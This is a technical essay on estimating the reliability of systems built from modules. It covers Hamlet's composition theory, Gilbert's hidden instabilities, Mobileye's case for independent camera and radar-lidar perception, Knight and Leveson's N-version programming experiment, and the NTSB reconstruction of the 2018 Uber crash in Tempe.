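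Another module can also change the mix, even if the customers stay the same. Say the shop receives 10,000 receipts, 9,900 of them printed. To save money, engineers add a cheap module in front that reads 9,800 of the easy printed ones and passes on any receipt for which its confidence is low. The original module now gets 100 printed receipts and 100 handwritten ones. Its failure rate rises from 0.3 to 10 percent, but it makes about 20 mistakes instead of 30. The system therefore makes fewer mistakes in total if the cheap module makes fewer than about ten. An engineer who watched only the original module's failure rate would conclude that something had gone badly wrong.

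### Passing the mix from one module to the next

To handle such chains, Hamlet and colleagues calculate how each module changes the mix. Let $S_i$ be the groups for one module and $U_j$ the groups for the module that follows. If $c(z)$ is the output for input $z$, the share of the next module's inputs that fall in $U_j$ is

$$k_j = \sum_i h_i\,\frac{|\{z \in S_i : c(z) \in U_j\}|}{|S_i|}$$

The tester runs the module on inputs from each group, counts where the outputs land, and weights the counts by how common each group is.

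Their worked example has a module A that computes $\sqrt{|x-13|}$ for whole numbers between −65,535 and 65,535, and passes the result to a module B. A's data sheet gives failure rates of 1 percent for negative inputs, none for zero and 0.1 percent for positive inputs. If 30 percent of inputs are negative, 10 percent are zero and 60 percent are positive, then

$$R_A = 0.3 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.999 = 0.9964$$

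Running A on a thousand sampled inputs from each of its two large groups gives the mix that reaches B:

| Input to B | B's failure rate | Share of B's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 10% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 0% | 10.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 0% | 14.1% |
| Above 100 | 2% | 75.7% |

B's reliability in this position is therefore about 0.985, and the two together come to $0.9964 \times 0.985 \approx 0.981$. (Hamlet and colleagues print 0.883, because they entered a failure rate of 1 for A's zero input where the data sheet has 0.)

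B's worst group of inputs doesn't lower the pair's reliability here, because A almost never produces a number that small. But suppose another supplier's version of A failed equally rarely but returned the negative root, which is also a valid square root. Every input to B would then fall in the first row of the table, and B's reliability would drop to 0.90 and the pair's to about 0.897. Both versions of A could pass their own unit tests if the specification didn't say which root to return.

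### Where the calculation breaks down

Multiplying the two reliabilities is valid only if the modules fail independently, and in ordinary programs they often don't. When a module calls another and uses the answer, its correctness depends on that answer. Hamlet and colleagues therefore restrict the theory to modules that make no outside calls. The original `decide` doesn't qualify because it fetched the order's age from a database, but the rewritten version does. For a program that must make an outside call, they propose splitting it into the code that runs before the call and the code that runs after, and treating each part as a module.

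Even then, if A gives wrong answers, the mix calculated from its outputs is wrong, and so is the reliability calculated for B. Hamlet and colleagues found some ways to make the error conservative but thought the problem needed more work.

Loops are harder to calculate than sequences. A designer has to work out the mix of inputs for each pass until the share still in the loop is small enough to ignore. That is manageable for a loop that usually runs twice, but an agent may go round its loop hundreds of times, and each action changes what the model reads at the next step.

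Within each group, the theory assumes that every input is equally likely, because people can barely estimate the shares of the groups, let alone the distribution inside them. But the receipt module's 20 percent failure rate on handwriting might arise because it fails on every receipt written in pencil and on no others. At a market where every stallholder uses a pencil, the true rate would then be 100 percent, though the data sheet would still give 20. A customer who wanted the module to fail could learn this and submit receipts written in pencil. Hamlet and colleagues acknowledge that a module can pass on exactly the inputs on which the next one fails, and so magnify the next module's failures "to an arbitrary degree".

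The theory also cannot predict how often a module and its backup will fail together. If two programs each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million runs. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Hamlet and colleagues call this the most important unsolved problem in high-reliability computing. Ariane 5's two inertial systems were an extreme case because they ran identical software.

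Mason (2002), in *Probabilistic Analysis for Component Reliability Composition*, tried to define the groups more rigorously. His method analyses a program's code and puts two inputs in the same group only if they trigger exactly the same sequence of instructions. One of his examples divides 20 by x, returns x if the result is below 3, and otherwise returns 3. For five equally likely inputs, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, the analysis finds three paths. The first returns 3 and covers 60 percent of inputs, the second returns x and covers 20 percent, and the third, where x is 0, covers the remaining 20 percent and ends in a division by zero. Real programs can have infinitely many paths, so the method generates the most common ones first and counts inputs on any path not yet generated as failures. The reliability estimate therefore starts too low and rises towards the true figure as more paths are generated.

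This caution is sensible, but the work it requires grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs and with the length of the path. In 2002 the method also handled only single numbers. Mason thought that arrays, streams and strings, which include prompts to language models, would need considerable research. His doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Program Analysis for Software Component Reliability*, calls the composition of module reliabilities "possible, if not currently plausible".

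The early paper reported only a preliminary trial on `grep`, a small Unix program for searching text, and Hamlet and colleagues expected the first experiments to show disagreements between calculated and measured reliability. Hamlet added experiments in a 2009 article in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, and his book *Composing Software Components* extends the theory to modules that store information from earlier inputs or run at the same time as others.

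They also admit that to work out the mix of inputs that reaches each module, a designer has to run the modules in order on sampled inputs. This is nearly all the work of running random tests on the assembled system, leaving out only the small amount of code that joins the modules. They suggest that it may be worth running that code too and checking the final answers, which would make it an integration test. The calculation still helps a designer compare possible arrangements or find which module is responsible for most of the failures, but it doesn't replace assembling the system and testing it.

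### A stable reading from an unstable machine

These calculations count only failures that somebody can detect. Connecting modules can also remove evidence of a failure, and control theory has an example small enough to check by hand. Here "observable" has Kalman's meaning, that the internal state can be determined from the readings, which is stronger than Freedman's.

Take two modules, which control engineers would call blocks. Block 1 has a state $x_1$, which is also its output, and an operator's input $u$. Block 2 receives $x_1$ as its input and has a state $x_2$ and an output $y$. A prime marks a rate of change:

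$$x_1' = x_1 + u, \qquad x_2' = -x_2 + x_1, \qquad y = x_1 - 2x_2$$

Each block is controllable and observable on its own. Block 1 is unstable because its state grows faster the larger it gets, but a tester can see this immediately because the block's output is its state. Block 2 is stable, and a tester who chooses its input $x_1$ and reads its output $y$ can calculate its state as $x_2 = (x_1 - y)/2$.

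With the blocks connected, the rate of change of the output is

$$y' = x_1' - 2x_2' = (x_1 + u) - 2(-x_2 + x_1) = -x_1 + 2x_2 + u = -y + u$$

The growing state has dropped out of the equation. If everything starts at zero and the operator sets $u$ to 1 and leaves it there, this happens:

| Seconds | Output $y$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 147 | 73 |
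| 10 | 1.00 | 22,025 | 11,012 |

The reading climbs smoothly to 1 and settles, as a stable system's would, while both internal states grow without limit. When block 2 was tested separately, the tester could work out its state because they had supplied $x_1$. In the composed system, the tester doesn't supply $x_1$ and knows only $u$ and $y$.

The operator's input still reaches both states, so the pair remains controllable in Kalman's sense, but that isn't enough for an operator who sees only the reading $y$. If a second run starts with $x_1$ higher by 2 and $x_2$ higher by 1, its output is identical at every moment, so an operator who sets $u$ by watching $y$ will do the same in both runs. The gap between the two values of $x_1$ grows from 2 to about 44,000 in ten seconds, so no rule for setting $u$ from $y$ can keep both runs within bounds.

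If the operator's input instead enters block 2 and block 2's output drives block 1, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ grows at a rate equal to itself. This growth now shows in the output, but no input affects it. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give the exact conditions for both problems in chains of blocks that each have one input and one output. Each block has natural modes of behaviour, such as block 1's exponential growth, and may also filter out certain patterns of input completely. A chain is unobservable exactly when the later block filters out a mode of the earlier one, and uncontrollable exactly when the earlier block filters out the input that would excite a mode of the later one.

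Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, proved the general result for linear systems. A chain of two blocks is controllable only if both blocks are, but that isn't sufficient, and the same holds for observability. When two blocks instead run side by side on the same input and the system adds their outputs, the pair is controllable and observable if both blocks are, provided that no mode of one has the same growth rate as a mode of the other. Two identical blocks break that condition, because only the sum of their outputs can be observed.

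He called the concealed growth a "hidden instability" and warned that it could physically damage a machine. He also found that published stability analyses had overlooked such modes. He suggested a simple check, which is to compare the total number of modes in the separate blocks with the number in the equation for the whole system. Here the blocks have one mode each, but $y' = -y + u$ has only one, so one is missing.

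Gilbert acknowledged that accidental cancellation is unlikely between unrelated blocks, but engineers often deliberately design one block to correct another. An inexact cancellation isn't much safer. If block 2's output is $x_1 - 2.002x_2$, an error of a tenth of a percent, the growth eventually appears in the reading, but $x_1$ has already reached about 100 by the time the reading is off by 0.1.

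Software modules, and neural networks in particular, are seldom linear, so Gilbert's theorem can't be used to estimate how often they hide each other's faults. But the example does show that observable modules don't guarantee an observable system, even when the system is much simpler and better understood than a language model with tools.

Linear systems have a remedy that uses the results of testing each block. Dahleh and colleagues prove that if each block is controllable and observable alone, then no mode of the connected system is hidden from an engineer who can add a signal at every block's input and read every block's output while the blocks are connected. In the chain above, one extra instrument on $x_1$, which chip designers would call a test point between the modules, would have shown the trouble within seconds. For a loop of two blocks, Dahleh and colleagues note that an unstable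 mode can be missing from any three of the four combinations of an added signal and a reading, so engineers need to check all four.

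## Mobileye's separate validation of two perception systems

Ariane 5's backup inertial system failed along with the main one because both ran the same software. Mobileye designs its self-driving cars around two perception modules that have as little in common as possible. One uses cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each module builds a full model of the road and everything on it. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production car has both modules.

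Mobileye argues that engineers can test each perception module separately, against a target that is practical to check, and then multiply the two failure rates. The product is supposed to be the very low rate that a driverless car needs. If this works, two practical tests can establish a failure rate for the combined system that almost nobody could measure directly.

### Perception errors and driving decisions

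Mobileye argues that whether there is a car ahead is a matter of fact, and that two people looking at the same scene will agree about it. A perception test therefore has a reliable way to judge whether the software's output is correct. Engineers can record sensor data while a person drives, label what was there, and run every new version of the software on the same recording. This is open-loop testing, because the software's output doesn't affect the next frame.

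Driving policy, the module that decides what the car does next, has no such oracle. Two people may disagree about whether a car should have yielded at an intersection, and a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if it had acted differently. The safest policy is also not always the best one. A car that crawls past every row of parked vehicles in case a child runs out will hold up traffic.

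Mobileye's solution is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed as limits on any driving policy. The rules don't predict what other drivers will do. They assume the worst behaviour that is still reasonable. For a car following another, the worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its response time $t$ and only then brakes, at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If their speeds are $v_f$ and $v_r$, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

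$$d = v_r t + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v_r + at)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is half a second, and $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the minimum distance between them is 79 metres. If a regulator lets the rear car assume that the one in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the distance falls to 60 metres. If the rear car must allow for a racing car that brakes at 20 m/s², the distance rises to 113 metres, and other drivers will keep cutting into the gap. Regulators can therefore choose the balance between safety and usefulness by setting a few numbers.

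Other rules cover cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive manoeuvres. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove that there are no collisions if every road user follows the rules. Somebody who breaks the rules can still hit a Mobileye car, but the Mobileye car will not have caused the accident. The company therefore aims for zero failures in its driving policy.

RSS is a contract in the software engineering sense, and it assumes that perception is accurate. If the perception modules measure a 70-metre gap as 80 metres, the car passes the 79-metre check while it is 9 metres too close. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, suggests adding some distance to allow for small measurement errors. He also uses the rules to decide which errors count as failures. Missing an object 50 metres off the road doesn't count, because detecting it would not have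 changed what the car did. Because RSS limits the driving policy, most of the remaining risk lies in perception errors that change what the car does.

### How many hours a test needs

If a module fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This is about 5 percent when $\lambda = 3/T$, so after $T$ hours with no failures, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about $3/T$. One failure during the test raises that bound to about $4.7/T$.

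Showing a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, takes about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 342 years. Showing a rate of $10^{-4}$ takes 30,000 hours, which the same cars can drive in less than two weeks. Mobileye gives similar figures, "tens of thousands" of hours for each of its modules and "hundreds of millions" for a system that merges all its sensor data before building a model of the road.

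If the modules fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

Two tests of 30,000 hours each then replace one of 300 million hours. When engineers change the camera software, they repeat only the camera test. They can reuse the same recordings, although recordings they also used to tune the software are weaker evidence. The calculation slightly overestimates how often both systems fail at once, because it counts two brief failures at opposite ends of an hour as simultaneous.

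### Missed obstacles and phantom ones

Multiplying the rates works for missed obstacles if the car brakes whenever either module reports an obstacle, but the false alarm rates then add up. Two modules that each report a phantom obstacle once in 10,000 hours will together make the car brake unnecessarily about once in 5,000 hours. Weast thinks this is merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider hard braking at high speed dangerous when a car is behind, which seems the safer assumption on a real motorway.

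Their 2017 paper therefore analyses three modules and a majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two modules make the same kind of error. Let $p$ be the largest chance that any one module misses an obstacle, and let $c$ measure how far the modules are from independence, so that any pair misses together with probability at most $c\,p^2$. There are three pairs, so the vote misses an obstacle with probability at most $3cp^2$. The same bound applies to phantom obstacles, so the vote errs with probability at most $6cp^2$ in total.

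Independent modules have a $c$ of 1. The paper aims for $10^{-9}$ per hour and concludes that on the order of $10^5$ hours of data is enough to test each module. With $p = 10^{-5}$, the bound is $6c \times 10^{-10}$, which meets the target only if $c$ is below about 1.7. If $c$ is 100, the bound is sixty times the target. The paper supports a low $c$ with an argument about how sensors work but doesn't measure $c$.

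A majority vote also needs a yes-or-no question, so it can't determine where the lane is. For such cases, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose the Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The primary module predicts the lane, the guardian judges whether that prediction is valid, and if it is not, the car uses the fallback module's prediction. The car uses a bad lane only if the primary and the guardian are both wrong, or if the guardian rejects the primary's lane and the fallback is wrong. If the three modules fail independently with probability $\epsilon$ each, the probability of using a bad lane is at most about $3\epsilon^2$, the same as for a majority vote. Mobileye's *Driving AI* applies the scheme to a braking decision, with the camera as the primary, radar as the guardian and lidar as the fallback.

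BMW's Personal Pilot L3 has a related design. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it drives using fused data from all its sensors but switches to a safe fallback path if the car breaks two or more safety constraints, each computed from a single sensor channel. Under the paper's interpretation of the industry standard ISO 26262, every channel must meet the original safety requirement by itself, even with redundancy. This doesn't directly conflict with Mobileye's lower target for each module, because the standard covers hardware faults and software bugs, while Mobileye's target concerns the rate of perception errors when the sensors are working. But redundancy doesn't justify lower software quality in either module.

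### A correlation of one percent

If two modules each fail with probability $p$ in a given hour and their failures have correlation $r$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 0.01$, the first term is $10^{-8}$ and the second is almost exactly $10^{-6}$, so the joint failure rate is about a hundred times higher than for independent modules. Even a correlation of 0.01 means that when the camera module fails, the radar-lidar module also fails about one time in a hundred, instead of one in ten thousand.

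Weather alone could produce more correlation than that. Suppose it snows heavily in one hour out of 1,000, and each module fails in 5 percent of those hours and in one out of 20,000 other hours. Both modules then average one failure in 10,000 hours and pass their separate tests. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, the modules fail together about 2.5 times in a million hours, nearly always in snow. That is 250 times the rate Mobileye would get by multiplying the two modules' average failure rates.

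Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras handle metal objects but struggle in bad weather. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss real objects while lidar tends to report phantom ones. They add that if the lidar reported many phantom objects, the car would slow down, and a slow car can stop safely. These differences are a good reason to expect a low correlation, but not one below 0.0001, and a correlation of 0.0001 already makes the joint failure rate double what it would be if the failures were independent.

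### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. It checked whether programs written for N-version programming fail independently. In this method, separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer.

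Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that one shared set wouldn't filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They compared the 241 values each produced per input with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

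Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail on the same input in about 127 of the million tests if they failed independently. This happened in 1,255 tests, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, which is too many to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

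Some pairs failed together far more often than average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. A system that ran both and needed only one to be right would have been no more reliable than program 8 alone. Other pairs never failed together, so nobody could have estimated a pair's joint failure rate from the two programs' separate rates.

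The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everybody, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

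Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from their results. They studied one problem, the programs had at most about a thousand lines, and the programmers were students, though many had worked professionally. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Language models have since made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with the idea again.

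The result doesn't apply directly to Mobileye, because all 27 programs read the same numbers, whereas a camera and a radar measure different things. Mobileye therefore has a better case for independence than any N-version system. But some scenes may be hard for both modules. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) gives the example of small, low obstacles that blend into the road, and a small, low object may also return little signal to a radar or lidar.

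Labels could also link the two systems' errors. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe an automatic process that labels training data with help from a powerful lidar. If that lidar fails to detect a certain kind of object, the camera module may never learn to detect it. If the same process also labels the test data, the oracle will count the miss as correct.

### Measuring the correlation

Engineers could try to measure how often the modules fail together. Suppose they know that the camera module fails once in 10,000 hours, and they want to show that the radar-lidar module also fails in no more than one in 10,000 of the hours when the camera module fails. By the $3/T$ rule, they need about 30,000 camera failures, none of which coincides with a radar-lidar failure. Collecting that many camera failures takes 300 million hours, the same amount of testing that validating the modules separately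 was meant to avoid.

| Joint failure rate to show (per hour) | Camera failures needed, none of them shared | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 30 | 300,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 300 | 3 million |
| $10^{-7}$ | 3,000 | 30 million |
| $10^{-8}$ | 30,000 | 300 million |

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software at NASA. They argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at very low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak for it to be treated as an axiom.

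Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, but few cars have lidar, and data from a car without it can't show when cameras and lidar fail together. A better approach is to test in conditions where joint failures are most likely. In the snow example, about 1,200 hours of driving in heavy snow would give a 95 percent chance of catching a joint failure, while ordinary driving would take 1.2 million hours to give the same chance. Hamlet and colleagues used this method when they measured failure rates separately for each kind of input. It works only if testers already suspect that snow could make both systems fail.

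Mobileye relies mostly on the design of the two modules to keep them from failing together. Within each module, it also uses different methods for the same job, such as recognising a vehicle by its appearance and locating it by triangulation between cameras. In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the modules to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are very unlikely to crash at the same moment. The analogy is fair for software crashes, but other problems can affect both phones at once, such as a local network outage or water damage.

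Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, objected in an article carried by MacSurfer that combining systems multiplies the ways they can fail and adds code that can have its own bugs. If that code fails dangerously once in a million hours, the combined system will fail dangerously at least that often, even if the two modules are perfectly independent.

### Recordings of somebody else's driving

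A perception module's measured failure rate also depends on who was driving during the recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use recordings of human drivers. They acknowledge in a footnote that the self-driving car's actions might change what its sensors pick up, but they consider the effect minor for any reasonable driving policy. They propose to correct for it with data augmentation, which means altering the recordings to imitate views the human driver never had.

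Suppose the camera module places the centre of the lane 20 centimetres too far to the left. In an open-loop test, this is a small error in one frame, and the next frame is still centred because a human was driving. When the system steers, the car moves left. The next image then shows a view that is rarer in the training data, so the error may grow and the car may drift further. Researchers have calculated how such errors build up for a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and Ariane 5's inquiry board asked for closed-loop tests for a similar reason. Augmentation can supply off-centre views, but engineers have to know which ones to add.

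The 2017 paper contains a strong argument against its own footnote. It points out that a simulator can predict accidents accurately for one driving policy and still be wrong about a new one. The new policy might, with a probability of $10^{-8}$, do something odd that confuses human drivers and that the simulator doesn't model. Recordings of human drivers have the same limitation, because they show how often perception fails when a human drives. The rate may well be only slightly different when the system drives, but even a small difference matters when the target is one failure in 100 million hours.

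The car's own driving can also make both modules fail at once. If it pulls up close behind a truck, the truck blocks the view of both the cameras and the lidar. RSS's limited-visibility rule requires the car to be cautious about what might be hidden, but the car depends on the same two modules to detect that its view is blocked.

### Mobileye's case since 2024

Mobileye's public case for safety now depends less on one failure rate. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, November 2024) sets two requirements. A self-driving system must fail no more often than human drivers do, and it must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the provider stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the first requirement insufficient because human accident figures include drunk and texting drivers.

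According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, the design requires at least two modules to fail before the whole system does, even for "black swans", Mobileye's term for rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce. This claim is more modest than a joint rate of $10^{-8}$ and easier to defend. Engineers can check in the design that no single sensor's mistake will cause a crash, but that check doesn't measure how often two sensors will be wrong at the same time.

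The numerical target has also become easier. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, give it as $10^7$ hours between failures in Mobileye's work with carmakers. Two modules that each fail once in 10,000 hours can fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent and still meet this target. Their failures can therefore have a correlation of just under 0.001, which is higher than the earlier target allowed but still far too small to confirm in 30,000 hours.

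Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) calls this approach "compound AI", meaning several specialised models that work together instead of one network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. Teams develop perception, planning and actuation independently, and different sensors and algorithms back each other up. RSS supplies rules that no model has to learn. Mobileye also uses end-to-end networks within this structure as another redundant module, which doesn't have to be very reliable by itself.

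Training is another reason to keep the sensors separate. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a toy problem with two sensors that are easy to learn from and one that is hard, each with an error rate of $\epsilon$. A network trained on all three together soon learns the easy ones, and then makes so few errors that it gets little signal for learning the hard one. Its error stays at about $\epsilon$ for roughly $1/\epsilon$ times as long as it would take to learn the hard sensor alone. Three separately trained networks with a majority vote reach an error on the order of $\epsilon^2$. The toy problem assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, so it supports training them separately but is not evidence that real sensors fail independently.

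Mobileye's newest tool, Meteor, searches driving data for recurring failures, such as those involving partly hidden pedestrians, and finds more examples to train on. The company doesn't use it for black swans, because nobody can train against a combination of conditions that will never recur. Mobileye relies on redundancy to protect against those events. The independence assumption therefore matters most for events so rare that engineers have almost no data on them.

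Mobileye says the German testing company TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing its safety processes, policies and organisation before certifying them under EU rules. Such a review can show that a company works carefully, but it doesn't measure how often the two perception systems fail together.

Driving in ordinary traffic will eventually provide some evidence. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the company plans to run its own cars in a US city. A thousand robotaxis that each drove 12 hours a day with both modules running would cover about 4.4 million hours a year. At that pace, showing a joint failure rate below $10^{-7}$ would take about seven years if the modules never failed together and nobody changed the software.

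## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

Like Mobileye's self-driving cars, the cars that Uber tested in Arizona in 2018 had two systems that could detect a pedestrian and brake. One was Uber's experimental driving system, and the other was the emergency brake that Volvo had built into the XC90s that Uber converted. Volvo's brake switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. On the night of 18 March, one of these cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe.

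The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software computed, in places at intervals of a tenth of a second. This detail lets readers examine whether each module did what its designers intended.

### The last six seconds

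The road was dry and lit, and the car was driving itself at about the speed limit of 45 mph. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat as the operator, to take over in an emergency. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Even with Uber's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 140 feet.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
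|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
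| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The car slowed slightly towards the end only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The predictions depended on the labels. The software gave each kind of object a usual goal, such as travelling along its lane, and combined the goal with the object's earlier positions. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. When a label changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. In outline, the rule was:

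```
if label != last_label:
    history = []
goal = usual_goal(label)
path = predict(goal, history)
```

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the system changed her label, it treated her as a new object that had never moved. When a label lasted long enough for the system to build up some history, it still assigned her the wrong goal, because vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, not across it. Even the prediction that triggered the alarm, 1.2 seconds before impact, was of a bicycle riding along the car's own lane.

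At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had planned to steer around a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² or change braking faster than 5 m/s³ to avoid a collision. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, to keep cars from braking violently when the system detected hazards that weren't there, as it sometimes did. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator with a sound or light when the delay began.

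When the second ended, the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to lessen an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay in braking probably mattered less than it seems to. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph, because the limit on how quickly braking could increase meant the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. Under the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

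### Which modules would have passed?

Whatever tests Uber ran, most of the modules did what their designs called for:

| Module | Design | Test against that design |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find objects around the car | Pass |
| Classification | Label each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or unknown | Fail for this woman |
| Path prediction | Combine the usual goal with positions since the last change of label | Pass |
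| Motion planning | Steer around an obstacle in the lane | Pass |
| Emergency handling | Wait one second, then brake hard only if that can prevent the collision | Pass |
| Volvo's emergency brake | Brake for pedestrians, but switch off when Uber's system drives | Pass |

Classification is the clear exception. The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this in one place to the lack of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to assign them a goal of crossing. Either way, a unit test with recordings of people pushing bicycles across a road at night could have exposed the problem. The lidar, radar and cameras all fed one classification process, so the car had no separate perception module, like those Mobileye uses, to contradict a wrong label.

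A unit test of the path-prediction module could easily have missed its fault, which was that it cleared an object's history when the object's label changed. The tester would have replaced the classification module with a test double, and would naturally have made it give each object one label, since real objects don't change type. The prediction module would then have kept its history and passed. A more suspicious tester could have changed the label partway through the test. The module would have failed if the tester based the expected result on how people walk and checked that it still predicted a crossing. But a tester who worked from the design would have checked that the new label cleared the history, and the module would have passed again.

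A code review might have found a problem in the emergency rules. The software began its one-second wait only if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision. After the wait, it braked hard only if the permitted braking could now prevent the collision. A car at 43 mph travels about 63 feet in a second, so a collision that braking could not prevent before the wait would be even harder to prevent afterwards, unless the obstacle moved or the operator acted. The rules therefore allowed hard braking mainly when the danger was already passing.

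Other faults were visible only when the modules ran together. The harm from label changes depended on how often the classification module changed labels on a real street and how the prediction module handled each change. In the terms of Hamlet and colleagues, the prediction module's data sheet needed a separate failure rate for objects whose labels change, and testers could learn how common those objects were only by running the classification module.

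Volvo's automatic brake worked by itself but not alongside Uber's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Uber and Volvo knew this, which is why the factory brake switched off. Volvo later simulated the crash with it switched on, in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the brake would have activated. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

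### The operator as part of the system

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She had completed three weeks of training and had travelled this route 73 times. During the crash trip she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

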